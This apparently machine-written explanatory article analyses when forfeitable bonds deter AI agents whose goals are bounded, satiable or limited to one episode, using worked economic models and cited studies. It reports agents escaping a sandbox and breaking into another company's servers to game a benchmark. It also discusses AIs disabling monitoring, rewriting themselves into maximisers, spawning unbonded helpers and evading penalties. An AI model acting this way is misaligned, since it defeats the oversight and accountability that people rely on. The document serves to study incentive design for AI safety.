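# Bounded, Satiable and Episode-Limited Goals: When Forfeiting a Bond Does Not Deter an AI Agent

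## What a bond is and what it asks of an agent's goals

A bond is money or another asset that someone hands over in advance and loses if they are found to have broken the rules. Losing all or part of it in this way is called forfeiture. Builders post performance bonds before they start on a public contract, and traders deposit margin with a clearinghouse. A bond can be used to compensate whoever was harmed, and it gives the person who posted it a reason to follow the rules. It can compensate others whatever that person wants, but it deters misconduct only if that person minds losing it.

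In 2026 several groups proposed bonds for AI agents, meaning programs built around a language model that trade, buy or write code with little supervision. A bond need not be money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists "compute bonds" as one option, in which an agent deposits hours of processor time or prepaid model use and loses them if it violates a contract. Designers can usually assume that losing a bond will hurt a person, since nearly everyone can use more money next week. But an AI agent might have a goal that extra money does not advance, or an objective that covers only what happens before the loss. The bond may belong to an operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, and in some schemes every penalty falls on a human owner, but the question here is how much forfeiture matters to the agent given its own goals.

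### From posting to settlement

The Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026 by researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, shows how a bond for an AI agent can work. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as a fixed sequence of signed steps. A user commissions a job, a "business agent" carries it out, an underwriter insures it for a premium, and an evaluator judges the result. Many jobs involve no bond. If the user risks only the fee, as with a slide deck, a third party holds the fee in escrow until the evaluator approves the work. The standard adds collateral when the business agent needs the user's own funds before anyone can check the outcome.

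Even then, the specification requires collateral only if the user buys the underwriter's cover and the underwriter asks for collateral. If the business agent refuses to post it, a human user can sign an override and carry the whole risk. Fortune (2026) described a stricter rule, reporting that AI service providers must post collateral before they get access to user funds.

Hua and colleagues give the example of a user named Andy who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The business agent bargains its fee up from $0.50 to $2. The underwriter approves the job, charges Andy a $0.20 premium and asks the business agent for $1 of collateral, which the agent locks in a vault. Andy's $10 then goes out, and the business agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt as evidence. The evaluator compares the receipt with the signed agreement. Settlement, when a bond goes back to its owner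 or is lost, comes only after this check. The vault returns the dollar if the job succeeded, or if it failed in a way the policy does not cover. If the evaluator finds a covered failure that the policy penalises, such as an unauthorised transfer, the business agent can lose some or all of the dollar. Before the job closes, Andy may also file a claim, which the underwriter pays up to an agreed limit.

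Disputes can delay settlement further. In *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft technical specification for contracts between agents, a verifier passes or fails each delivery. If the delivery passes, the seller is paid immediately, but the seller's bond stays locked for a "challenge window" during which anyone may submit proof of fraud. A new verdict on that proof overrides the old one. In the sample contract, the price is $180, the bond is $18 and the window lasts an hour. If the seller has subcontracted any of the work, the bond also stays locked until those contracts are final.

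The collateral in Andy's job is a weak deterrent. A business agent that simply kept the $10 would lose its $1 collateral and forgo its $2 fee, leaving it $7 better off than if it had done the work (ignoring its reputation and the law). The collateral mainly serves to share losses with the underwriter. The simulation that accompanies the standard does not test deterrence, because each simulated job fails with a probability that does not depend on the collateral. Hua and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated jobs and found 12% to 23% fewer failures with underwriting than without, across a range of premium levels. Failures fell only because some risky jobs never went ahead after a provider declined to post collateral.

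### How large a bond has to be

Suppose an agent wants money without limit and values every extra dollar equally. Breaking the rules would bring it a gain of G dollars. Someone catches the breach with probability p, and the agent then loses a bond of B dollars but keeps what it gained. If it behaves, it gets the bond back and gains nothing extra. Defection is therefore worth G − pB to it on average, and the bond deters it if

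pB ≥ G, which is the same as B ≥ G/p.

When the two sides are equal, the agent has no preference, and the usual convention counts that as deterrence. With p = 0.8 and G = $100, the bond has to be at least $125, because an 80% chance of losing $125 costs $100 on average. As detection becomes less likely, the minimum bond rises to $200 at p = 0.5, $1,000 at p = 0.1 and $10,000 at p = 0.01. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) arrives at the same ratio of gain to detection probability for operators who might misreport what sort of agent they run. It concludes that where detection is very rare, either the checking has to improve or some of the risk is "not financially bondable".

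Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit the economist Gary Becker with reviving it in 1968. The legal version usually bases the fine on the harm done. Their earlier essay, *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), gives the example of a $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of detection, which leads to a fine of $4,000. A fine of that size is meant to allow any act worth more to the offender than the harm it causes, so a bond meant to prevent the breach altogether has to match the offender's gain instead.

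The required bond depends on whether a caught agent keeps its gain. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a proposal for policing false claims in supply chains, derives the bond for both cases. If detection reverses the gain, the agent collects G only when it escapes, and the required bond falls to G(1 − p)/p, or $25 in the example above. Cochinescu still treats the larger figure as the safer design target, because the counterfeit part may be installed and the payment cleared before anyone proves the fraud. Sharma's rule also covers the cases in between. With P for the price, q for the probability of detection and E for whatever the buyer pays out before the verdict, the bond must be at least P(1 − q)/q + E. This equals the smaller bond when the buyer pays nothing early and rises to the larger one, P/q, when the buyer pays everything early.

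Mistakes also increase the bond required. Polinsky and Shavell point out that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, since someone who may be punished anyway has less to gain from being innocent. If honest agents lose their bonds 5% of the time, the bond in the example has to rise from $125 to about $133 ($100 divided by 0.75).

### What the inequality takes for granted

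All of this arithmetic assumes that the lost money matters to the agent, and that it still matters when the loss occurs. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the loss comes after the work is finished and judged, and under PACT it can come even after the seller has been paid. The gain and the loss must also be in the same units to be compared. Cochinescu names two further simplifications, that the agent is risk-neutral and faces the choice only once, and expects that relaxing either would only strengthen deterrence.

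That expectation is reasonable for a firm in a supply chain but less so for an AI agent. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on whether agents that nobody controls should have to hold assets, soniafpearson observes that money changes behaviour "only for entities with something to lose", and only if they will still be around to lose it.

Worked examples nearly always put both sides in dollars, which makes the question of units easy to overlook. The same essay recalls an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark in order to get a perfect score. No dollar figure for G describes that gain unless the agent would trade points for dollars at some rate, and an agent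 that cares only about the score might not trade at all. In such cases, v can stand for the gain measured by the agent's own goals, and L for its loss from forfeiture on the same scale. The condition becomes pL ≥ v, which no longer includes B, and L can be very small even when the bond is very large.

### Three kinds of limited goal

An agent has a *bounded utility* if its measure of how well things are going has an upper limit, which it may approach without ever reaching. One example is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how quickly extra money loses value. If α is 0.01 per dollar, the agent's first $100 raises its utility from 0 to 0.63, while another $100 on top of $1,000 adds about 0.00003. Economists call this pattern constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because the agent's attitude to a given money gamble stays the same however rich it gets. *Risk-Averse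 AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such AIs would, for instance, take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, as would the agent in the example.

Bounded utility breaks the assumption about units, because a dollar no longer has a fixed value to the agent. This is harmless, even helpful, when the temptation is also money. Polinsky and Shavell note that risk-averse people are easier to deter than risk-neutral ones. It becomes a problem when the temptation is something else, such as the benchmark score. The upper bound on the agent's utility for money then also limits L, so past some point a larger bond adds almost no deterrence.

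A *satiable goal* is one that the agent can meet completely at some finite level, after which more adds nothing. Every satiable goal gives a bounded utility, but the reverse does not hold, since the CARA agent's utility is bounded and yet more money always raises it a little. An agent with a satiable goal might want only to have $1,000 on hand for next year's server bill, and have $5,000 including its bond. Forfeiting $125 would leave it with $4,875 and its goal just as fulfilled as before. The most basic assumption, that the lost money matters, fails here only because the agent has so much to spare. If it had $1,050, the same forfeiture would leave it $75 short.

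The last kind of goal is limited in time. An episode is the stretch of activity over which an agent is scored, such as one task or one run-through in training, and an *episode-limited objective* counts only what happens before the episode ends. If a bond settles after that, the assumption that the money matters to the agent when the loss arrives is false. For example, a trading agent's objective might be its account balance at five o'clock, while its bond settles the next morning. Until five, the agent may want money without limit, and a forfeiture at four would count against it as much as any other loss of the same size. But a forfeiture at nine the next morning falls outside its horizon, which is how far ahead it gives weight to consequences, so it makes no difference whether the bond is $125 or $1 million.

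### Indifference is not temptation

An agent that does not mind losing its bond does not necessarily want to break the rules. If L is zero, the bond does not affect the agent's choice, which then depends on whether v, its gain from defection, is above zero.

For the agent with $5,000 and a $1,000 goal, neither stealing $100 nor losing $125 affects whether it meets its goal. The bond therefore does not deter it, but it has no motive to steal. The trading agent is just as indifferent to what happens in the morning, but it does have a motive for fraud. A fraudulent trade at half past four would raise the balance it cares about, so v is positive and the bond does nothing to offset it. Asking only whether the agents fear forfeiture would not reveal this difference.

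Bonds are also only part of why people follow rules. soniafpearson argues that the legal system punishes only a small share of offences and works because most people choose to comply most of the time. The threat of loss mainly discourages occasional violations. The essay leaves open whether AI agents will share that inclination to comply. If an agent did, and treated rule-breaking as bad in itself, v could be negative and the agent would comply without a bond. If v and L are both exactly zero, the agent's goals favour neither complying nor breaking the rule, and its conduct depends on something else, such as habits left over from training.

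## How much a bond deters an agent that can have enough

The condition pL ≥ v does not specify L. For an agent that can have enough money, L depends on the agent's wealth outside the bond, which can matter more than the size of the bond. Let w0 be this other wealth, with B, G and p as before, and suppose the agent keeps G even if caught. An honest agent ends up with w0 + B. An agent that breaks the rules ends up with w0 + B + G if it escapes and w0 + G if caught. The effect of the bond depends on how the agent values these three amounts.

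### A fixed target

Suppose the agent values every dollar equally up to a target of $1,000 and places no value on money beyond that. Its utility is u = min(w, w*), where w is its wealth and w* is the target. It has $600 besides the bond.

If the agent can steal $500, it reaches its $1,000 target even when caught, because it still has $600 of its own. Defection is therefore worth the full 1,000 to it, whatever the chance of detection. With a $300 bond, honesty leaves it at $900, so it does better to steal. With a bond of $400 or more, honesty also reaches the target, and the agent has no preference. Whenever w0 + G ≥ w*, a bond can at most make the agent indifferent between honesty and theft. No larger bond would break this tie, and something as slight as a saving in effort could tip the agent towards theft. Counting this tie as deterrence is therefore riskier than counting one that an extra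 dollar of bond would break.

If the agent can steal only $200 and has posted a $400 bond, honesty is worth $1,000 to it for certain. Defection is worth $1,000 if it escapes and $800 if it is caught, or 1,000 − 200p on average, where p is the probability of detection. Any chance of detection therefore deters it, because getting the bond back is enough to reach its $1,000 target and the stolen money would be worth nothing extra to it. At p = 0.01, deterring a risk-neutral agent that could steal the same $200 would take a bond of $20,000.

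A bond of less than $400 can also work in this case. If the bond B is between $200 and $400, honesty is worth $600 + B and defection is still worth $1,000 − $200p. The bond therefore has to be at least $400 − $200p, which is $300 at p = 0.5. A bond below $200 fails even if detection is certain, because the agent would forfeit less than it stole.

Confiscating the gain makes a bigger difference to this agent than to one that wants money without limit. If detection also reverses the $500 theft, a caught agent is back at $600. The required bond is then $400(1 − p), or $200 at p = 0.5. Without confiscation, the most any bond could do was make the agent indifferent between stealing and not stealing.

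### A limit that the agent never reaches

An agent with CARA utility, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), has no such target. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that, with α = 0.01 per dollar, such an agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing about as much as a sure $38.

To find the bond that deters it from stealing G, compare the expected utility of honesty and defection. Honesty is at least as good when

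e^(−α(w0 + B)) ≤ (1 − p)e^(−α(w0 + B + G)) + p·e^(−α(w0 + G)).

Multiplying both sides by e^(α(w0 + B + G)) removes w0 altogether and leaves e^(αG) ≤ (1 − p) + p·e^(αB). Solving for the bond gives

B ≥ (1/α) ln[(e^(αG) − (1 − p))/p],

where ln is the natural logarithm. For α = 0.01, G = $100 and p = 0.5, the expression in square brackets is about 4.44 and its logarithm is 1.49, so the bond has to be about $149. A risk-neutral agent would need $200.

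The gap widens as detection becomes less likely. The table gives the smallest bond that deters a $200 theft by each kind of agent.

| Chance of detection | Risk-neutral agent | Agent with a $1,000 target and $600 besides the bond | CARA agent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $250 | $240 | $220 |
| 0.5 | $400 | $300 | $262 |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | $380 | $417 |
| 0.01 | $20,000 | $398 | $646 |

When detection becomes ten times rarer, the risk-neutral agent's bond must be ten times larger. The CARA agent's bond rises by only about $230 between the last two rows, and the agent with the target never needs a bond larger than its $400 shortfall. These last two agents value the dollars they would lose more than the dollars they would gain. The bond still must exceed G unless detection is certain, because a caught agent keeps what it stole.

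The formula does not contain w0, so the same bond deters a poor CARA agent and a rich one. As Forethought points out, the required bond would change with wealth under any other kind of risk aversion. The formula requires a value for α, which the bond's designer may not know. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for economies of autonomous agents, leaves to future work a rule for setting forfeitures by agents' risk-aversion coefficients. The formula above is such a rule for the simplest case, a single monetary temptation.

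### Why wealth cancels out

An extra $500 of wealth multiplies the value of any further dollar to the CARA agent by e^(−5), or about 0.007. Satiation therefore shrinks the value of what the agent might steal and the value of what it might forfeit by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger. For the agent with a fixed target and wealth well above it, both values are zero.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses the analogy of a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog respond more to the trainer's food, but makes it less inclined to help if there is a spilled stash of food nearby. Feeding the dog weakens both effects.

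A satiated agent barely cares about gaining or losing money. On a scale where going from nothing to unlimited wealth is worth 1, unlimited further wealth is worth only 0.007 to the CARA agent once it has $500, so almost any other motive would outweigh the prospect of more money.

### A prize in another currency

Suppose that breaking the rules brings the agent a prize other than money, such as the benchmark score that OpenAI's agents were after, and that the prize adds the same v to its utility however much money it has. An agent that defects gains v for certain and loses its bond with probability p. Forfeiture takes its wealth from w0 + B down to w0, which costs it

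L = e^(−αw0) − e^(−α(w0 + B)) = e^(−αw0)(1 − e^(−αB)).

The bond deters it if

p·e^(−αw0)(1 − e^(−αB)) ≥ v.

Increasing B brings the last bracket closer to 1 but never past it, so no bond can deter by more than p·e^(−αw0). With p = 0.5 and α = 0.01, this ceiling is 0.5 for an agent with no wealth besides the bond. It falls to 0.18 at $100 of other wealth, 0.07 at $200 and about 0.003 at $500. Better detection raises the ceiling, up to a maximum of e^(−αw0) when every breach is caught.

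The required bond can grow very quickly as an agent approaches this limit. For example, a prize worth 0.1 is worth about as much to the agent as its first $10.50. At p = 0.5, a $22 bond is enough to deter the agent if it has no other money. The required bond rises to $78 if the agent has $100 in other money, $227 if it has $150, and $467 if it has $160. With $161 or more, no bond is large enough.

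This is why the dangerous case is one where the prize is in a different currency from the bond. As the agent gets richer, the bond matters less to it, but the prize stays just as attractive. Deterrence is also limited for the agent with the fixed target. Losing a bond can set it back by no more than its shortfall, w* − w0, so the bond deters by at most p(w* − w0), which is zero once the agent has reached its target by other means.

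More caution about money makes this worse. Dhoot and colleagues tried to train four open models to follow the CARA curve with α = 0.01, and one, Gemma-4-31B, turned down every good bet in a test close to the point of indifference. If a model's α were 0.02 instead of 0.01, a bond of $131, rather than $149, would be enough to deter the $100 theft at even odds of detection. But for a prize in another currency, the ceiling at $200 of other wealth would fall from 0.07 to 0.009.

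### What money cannot buy

One objection is that money can buy nearly anything, so few prizes are really separate from it. Forethought relies on this in arguing that AIs should be risk-averse about real resources. Suppose an AI wants paperclips without limit and each extra dollar always buys it one more paperclip. If it understands this and acts on it, it must also want money without limit. An AI that has enough money must therefore have some limit on its desire for the things money buys.

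The argument narrows the problem, but it works only where the agent can buy what it wants. An agent cannot necessarily buy a benchmark score, and paying for one might defeat the score's purpose. Redwood Research gives other examples of wants that a developer could not easily satisfy, including influencing the weights of the deployed model and disabling monitoring. A developer would presumably refuse to sell either at any price, so money would not satisfy an agent that wanted them.

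The currency of the bond matters for the same reason. Forethought considers a cheaper scheme in which a developer pays AIs in points, a score the developer controls, and rejects it because an AI could be risk-averse about points and still want paperclips almost without limit. Likewise, a bond posted in points could deter an agent tempted by more points but do almost nothing to deter one tempted by paperclips.

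*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents do not value money by default, so it is unclear how fines could deter them. For an agent that does not value money, L is zero from the start. A satiable agent's L can start large and shrink as the agent earns, so a bond that deterred it at first might stop doing so even if its goals stay the same.

Suppose 90% of an AI's motives take few resources to satisfy and the other 10% are ambitious and misaligned. Redwood Research warns that once the easily satisfied motives are met, the ambitious ones determine what the AI does. It adds that the easily satisfied motives would still make the AI much more averse to getting caught. That depends on whether getting caught would take away what satisfied them.

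### Money inside the bond and money outside it

So far, w0 has stayed fixed as the bond has grown, which means an agent with a larger bond has also been richer. This fits a case where an operator puts up the bond and the agent receives it for good behaviour. An agent that posts its own money moves it from w0 into B, which has a different effect.

Suppose the CARA agent has $500 in all and half of all breaches are caught. If it posts $100 and keeps $400, the bond deters only breaches whose prize is worth less than about 0.006. That threshold rises to 0.18 if the agent posts $400, and to just under 0.5 if it posts everything, because it stands to lose a larger share of the same wealth.

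The fixed target gives the same result. Suppose an agent has $1,000 in all, including its bond, and a chance to steal $500. If the bond is $400, the agent has no reason to prefer honesty, since getting caught would leave it with $1,100, which still meets its target. If the bond is $600, getting caught would leave it with $900, which is below the target, so any chance of detection deters it. Earlier, no bond could make the agent prefer honesty because $600 of its money could not be forfeited.

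The size of a bond is a poor guide to how well it deters a satiable agent unless we also know what the agent would keep after forfeiting it. Money that the agent has already received and can spend freely makes every later bond a weaker deterrent when the agent is tempted by a prize other than money. Payments that stop when the agent misbehaves, as in proposals to pay risk-averse AIs, work more like part of the bond.

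### Gambling to reach a target

Neither agent so far would accept a bet that loses money on average, but an agent that cares only about reaching a target might. Suppose it needs $1,000, and $999 is no better to it than nothing. It has $600, a $300 bond and a chance to steal $200. If it stays honest, it ends up with $900 and is certain to fail. If it steals and escapes, it has $1,100. If it is caught, it loses the bond but keeps the $200, which leaves it with $800, and that is no worse to it than $900. With a 90% chance of detection, stealing costs it $70 on average, but it steals anyway because that gives it a 10% chance of reaching the target.

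Raising the bond to $399 has no effect. At $400, the agent can reach its target by being honest, so any chance of detection deters it from cheating. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether honesty would get it to the target, and the size of the penalty hardly matters unless it would. If the agent has only $900 in all, making it post more of its own money does not help, because it would still fall short of the target.

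De Courson and Nettle found the same pattern in a formal model of crime in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (2021). Their agents repeatedly choose between working alone, cooperating and exploiting others. More resources are always better for them, and falling below a "desperation threshold" carries an extra penalty. By default, successful exploitation gains 5 units, while punishment takes away 10 and happens a third of the time, so exploitation gains nothing on average. Agents near or below the threshold should still exploit, because exploitation is the quickest way back above it. Doubling the punishment barely changes this result, even though exploitation then loses resources on average. Raising the chance of punishment to 90% changes it only modestly.

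De Courson and Nettle also tried punishments so weak or so rare that exploiting others gained an agent more resources on average than it lost. Both the desperate and the well-off then exploited, and only agents in the middle held back, since punishment could drag them below the threshold. The well-off agents exploited because they still wanted more resources. A satiable agent with plenty of money would lack that motive, but a prize other than money could still tempt it, and it would have just as little to fear from a fine. A bond is most effective against an agent that will reach its target if it gets the bond back and miss it otherwise.

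People in experiments behave partly as the model predicts. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports four online experiments in which a total of 1,000 adults played for points that converted into money. In the third experiment, a theft was equally likely to gain 10 points or to lose either 15 or 30, so stealing lost points on average. Some players also lost 20 cents for every round they spent below 200 points. Their odds of stealing were about 3.3 times higher below 200 points than above. Among players without this penalty, being below 200 made no difference.

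The experiment did not confirm that desperate players ignore the size of the punishment. The harsher punishment seemed to reduce stealing somewhat, though the evidence was weak, and Radkani and colleagues found no sign that the threshold made players less sensitive to the punishment's size. This may be partly because the design made getting caught harmful even to a desperate player. Successful cooperation earned 5 points a round, so a player who lost 30 needed six successful rounds to recover them and could incur the penalty in each one. The agent in the example above has no such reason to avoid a larger loss, because $800 and $900 are equally useless to it.

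An older experiment shows that temptation can depend strongly on the distance to a goal. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 students to make words from seven letters in one-minute rounds and then report whether they had made nine. Some students earned $2 for each round they reached nine, some had the same goal without pay, and the rest only had to do their best. When students had made eight valid words, 48% of those with a paid goal claimed nine, compared with 34% of those with an unpaid goal and 15% of those with no goal. In the two groups with goals, students who lied in only some rounds had made an average of 7.5 words when they lied and 5.0 when they told the truth.

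The students believed they were anonymous, so the experiment measures temptation, not the effect of a penalty. It also does not prove that they valued only reaching nine words, since a lie about one word may be easier to excuse than a lie about four. The result for unpaid goals is still relevant to bonds because those students lied for something other than money. Schweitzer and colleagues found no significant difference overall between paid and unpaid goals.

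There is some evidence that targets make language models gamble too. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models, all small or old by current standards. In each round, a model could stop or choose one of three bets that lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. It also raised the share of choices that went to the riskiest bet from 26–32% to 38–42%, although that bet lost as much on average as the safest one. Telling the models to maximise their final balance had no such effect.

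This fits an agent that needs a lucky win to reach its target. But the models broke no rules and had no bond to lose, so the experiment shows only that they were willing to take risks. In 25% to 37% of the games with a target prompt, the model also openly raised its target during play, which casts doubt on whether a goal of this kind ever counts as finished.

### Before and after the goal is met

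The order of events can matter as much as the amounts. Suppose an agent's only goal is to pay a $1,000 bill in full on Friday, and it values success at 1 and failure at 0. It has $999 and a $1 bond that settles on Thursday. If it lost the bond, it would be a dollar short and miss the payment, so L is 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the bond deters it from pursuing any prize in another currency worth up to 0.5, which is the most a bond of any size could achieve. Once the bill is paid, losing even a $1 million bond would not affect the agent's goal, so L would be zero.

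A bond that settles late can fail to deter misconduct even when the misconduct comes before the bill is due. Suppose the agent with $600, a $400 bond and a chance to steal $200 wants to pay as much of the bill as it can on Friday. If the bond settles on Thursday, any chance of detection deters the theft, as before. If it settles on Saturday, the agent cannot use the $400 on Friday whether or not it steals. It can then pay $600 of the bill if it is honest and $800 if it steals. The forfeiture comes too late to change either amount, so neither a larger bond nor certain detection would deter the theft.

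In this case the delay also creates the temptation, because the agent would have had no use for the stolen $200 if it had got its $400 back in time. PACT's challenge window could similarly tempt a seller that needs its bond back before the window closes. An agent that can choose when to misbehave has a reason to finish its goal first, provided that it then regards the goal as finished for good.

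## Why an agent with a finishable goal may still have something to lose

An agent with an achievement goal, such as delivering a file, is done once it meets the goal, but an agent with a maintenance goal, such as keeping a server running, has to keep meeting it month after month. The agent with a maintenance goal can therefore use a returned bond as a reserve.

Suppose an agent values a year without a server outage at 1 and a year with any outage at 0. Its income covers its ordinary costs, but each month there is a 2% chance of a fault that costs $500 to repair. It has posted a $500 bond, which settles before the first month begins. Getting the bond back matters only if there is exactly one more fault than the agent's other money can cover. The probability of this is L, the agent's loss from forfeiture. The table gives L for this agent and for one that must avoid outages for ten years.

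| Money besides the bond | L over one year | L over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| $1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.21 |

With $1,000 in reserve, the agent has almost nothing to lose over one year, but about 140 times as much over ten. If half of all breaches are caught, the bond deters it from prizes worth up to about 0.0007 over one year and 0.11 over ten. The agent with $5,000 and a $1,000 server bill did not mind losing $125 because its goal ended with next year's bill, but it probably would mind if it wanted the server to run for decades.

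### The task of making sure

An agent with an achievement goal can still have a use for money, because it can rarely be certain that it has succeeded. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that all 32 meet the specification. Each check would make it a little more confident, though by less than the one before.

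Yudkowsky (2016) makes the same argument in *AI Alignment* about a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so its utility is bounded. But it still prefers a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9% chance. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, if the robot has spare resources, it will always look for ways to use them to raise the probability slightly.

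An agent may also want its success to last. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* is part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The piece describes a superintelligence that wants only to paint one car red. The AI could still spend energy making extra sure the car was red and building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

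How much a bond is worth to such an agent depends on how much other money it has. Suppose the agent has delivered its file and thinks there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with it. It values success at 1, and every $100 it spends on checks and corrections halves the remaining risk. If it has no other money, a $100 bond is worth 0.005 to it, and a bond of any size is worth less than 0.01. If it has $500 besides the bond, it can cut the risk to about 0.03% without the bond, so a $100 bond is worth only about 0.00016.

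These small values can be enough to deter theft. If the agent would also spend stolen money on checks, its utility follows the CARA curve at a hundredth of the scale. The gain and the loss shrink by the same factor, so the required bond stays the same. At even odds of detection, a $159 bond deters a $100 theft however much other money the agent has. A bond could at most make an agent that was just past its target indifferent between stealing and not stealing. But the preference for honesty in the agent that spends on checks is so slight that almost any other motive could reverse it.

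A prize in another currency is much harder to offset. If the agent has a 50% chance of being caught, no bond can deter it from a prize worth more than 0.005, or more than about 0.00016 if it has another $500.

The agent's wish to make sure can also give it a reason to break the rules, for instance by taking over someone else's computers to run more checks. Suppose this removed the whole 1% risk, and getting caught did not bring the risk back. Then no bond would deter the agent, even if detection were certain, because an honest agent would always have some risk left, however much it could spend. If detection did undo the benefit, a $100 bond would be enough when the agent had an even chance of being caught.

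This argument assumes that checking takes nothing the agent values. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps testing only if testing has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility. Suppose each $100 check also takes effort that the agent considers as bad as 0.0001 of added risk. The sixth check is still worth making, since it removes about 0.00016 of risk, but the seventh removes only about 0.00008. The agent therefore stops after six checks and has no use for more than $600, whether from theft or a returned bond. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, defines a "Task" as a goal with limits on space, time, how fully it can be achieved, and the effort it requires. If only achievement is limited, the agent still has a reason to keep checking.

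Bostrom also notes that agents that can't easily acquire resources may find that getting more is not worth the effort. This describes an agent with a small budget today better than it describes the superintelligence in the example.

### One want that never runs out

Most agents probably want more than one thing. The book's supplement compares a person's desire for oxygen, which is satisfied once there is enough, with the desire to improve the world, which may never run out. Someone who has both desires is still never fully satisfied. Similarly, an AI with many wants would keep seeking resources if even one of those wants had no limit, and the more complicated its goals, the more likely it is to have such a want.

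This could help bonds deter such an agent. Suppose an agent has met its main goal, which it values at 1, but also wants paperclips without limit. Each paperclip costs $1 and is worth 0.00001 to it, so every extra dollar is also worth 0.00001, however rich the agent is. If it could steal $100 and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the required bond would be $200, the same as for an agent that cared only about money, because the small weight on paperclips shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

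The weight does affect deterrence when the prize is something other than money. Deterring the agent from a prize worth 0.1 units of utility would require a bond of $20,000 at the same odds. That bond is large but finite, whereas no bond would deter the CARA agent from the same prize once it had $161 or more of other money.

However, a want can be impossible to satisfy without making money matter this much. The supplement counts an AI that is never quite certain of its success as unsatisfied, and such an AI would always prefer more resources. But the agent with the 1% risk is never certain either, and its loss from forfeiture cannot exceed 0.01. Deterrence has no ceiling only if the agent has a want whose value grows without limit as the agent spends more.

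The endless want must also be for something money can buy. Otherwise it can raise v while leaving L unchanged, which is the worst combination for a bond. Even when money serves the want, the want gives the agent a reason to steal that a fully satisfied agent would lack. The argument appears in the supplement as a warning that a superintelligence would use up the resources people need. An AI capable of that could presumably also stop anyone from collecting its bond.

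### Agents that settle for enough

A satiable agent might also stop being satiable. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of the best possible result. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficer behaves differently depending on whether it has reached its acceptable range, while a maximiser always looks for the single best option.

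In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its target is nine paperclips, for example, being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough. A maximiser with the same utility function always picks the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes does not. Expected utility is therefore at least as high if the agent becomes a maximiser, unless others penalise it for being one. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach its target.

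A commenter on the essay gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and so expect nine overall, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

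Armstrong's exception for penalties could cover a bond. If Sally would forfeit a bond for rewriting herself as a maximiser, even a tiny expected loss would put her below her target of nine paperclips. But a satisficer that expects to exceed its target can lose some of the surplus and still reach it. If the larger prize were 20 paperclips, Sally would expect 14 as a maximiser, and the expected forfeiture would have to be worth more than five paperclips to put her below her target.

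Another commenter objected that Armstrong had left the target out of the utility function. If nine paperclips are as good as ten to Sally, she expects 8.5 at best whether or not she rewrites herself, so she has no reason to. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. But the distinction matters for bonds, because the agents with fixed targets in the previous section are of the commenter's kind, and Armstrong's argument gives them no reason to start wanting unlimited money.

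A satisfied agent could still build a harder-working one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the book's supplement, compares a lazy AI to a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do all their work. The satisfied agent might not care what its helper did next. If the helper had posted no bond, it would have nothing to forfeit, and the first agent already had enough, so losing its own bond would not affect it. To deter the helper, a bond would have to cover the helper's conduct, stay locked while the helper was running, and be money that the helper itself wanted back.

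An agent built to pursue its goal until it meets some criterion and then stop could still leave a maximiser behind. A commenter on Armstrong's essay described agents that stop as an important class, but another comment in the same discussion warned that a rule against becoming or releasing a maximiser would be very tricky to write. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the supplement, grants that developers could penalise an AI in training for doing more than a task required. It predicts that this would be a "surface patch" that would not survive in a superintelligence, and that companies would not pay for it anyway because persistent agents are more profitable.

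The prediction about superintelligence rests on a general view, rather than an experimental result, that planning is simpler and more stable when an agent pursues a goal without limit than when it does just enough to meet it. Even if the prediction is right, today's agents could still stop reliably on ordinary tasks.

### Whether language models stop at a target

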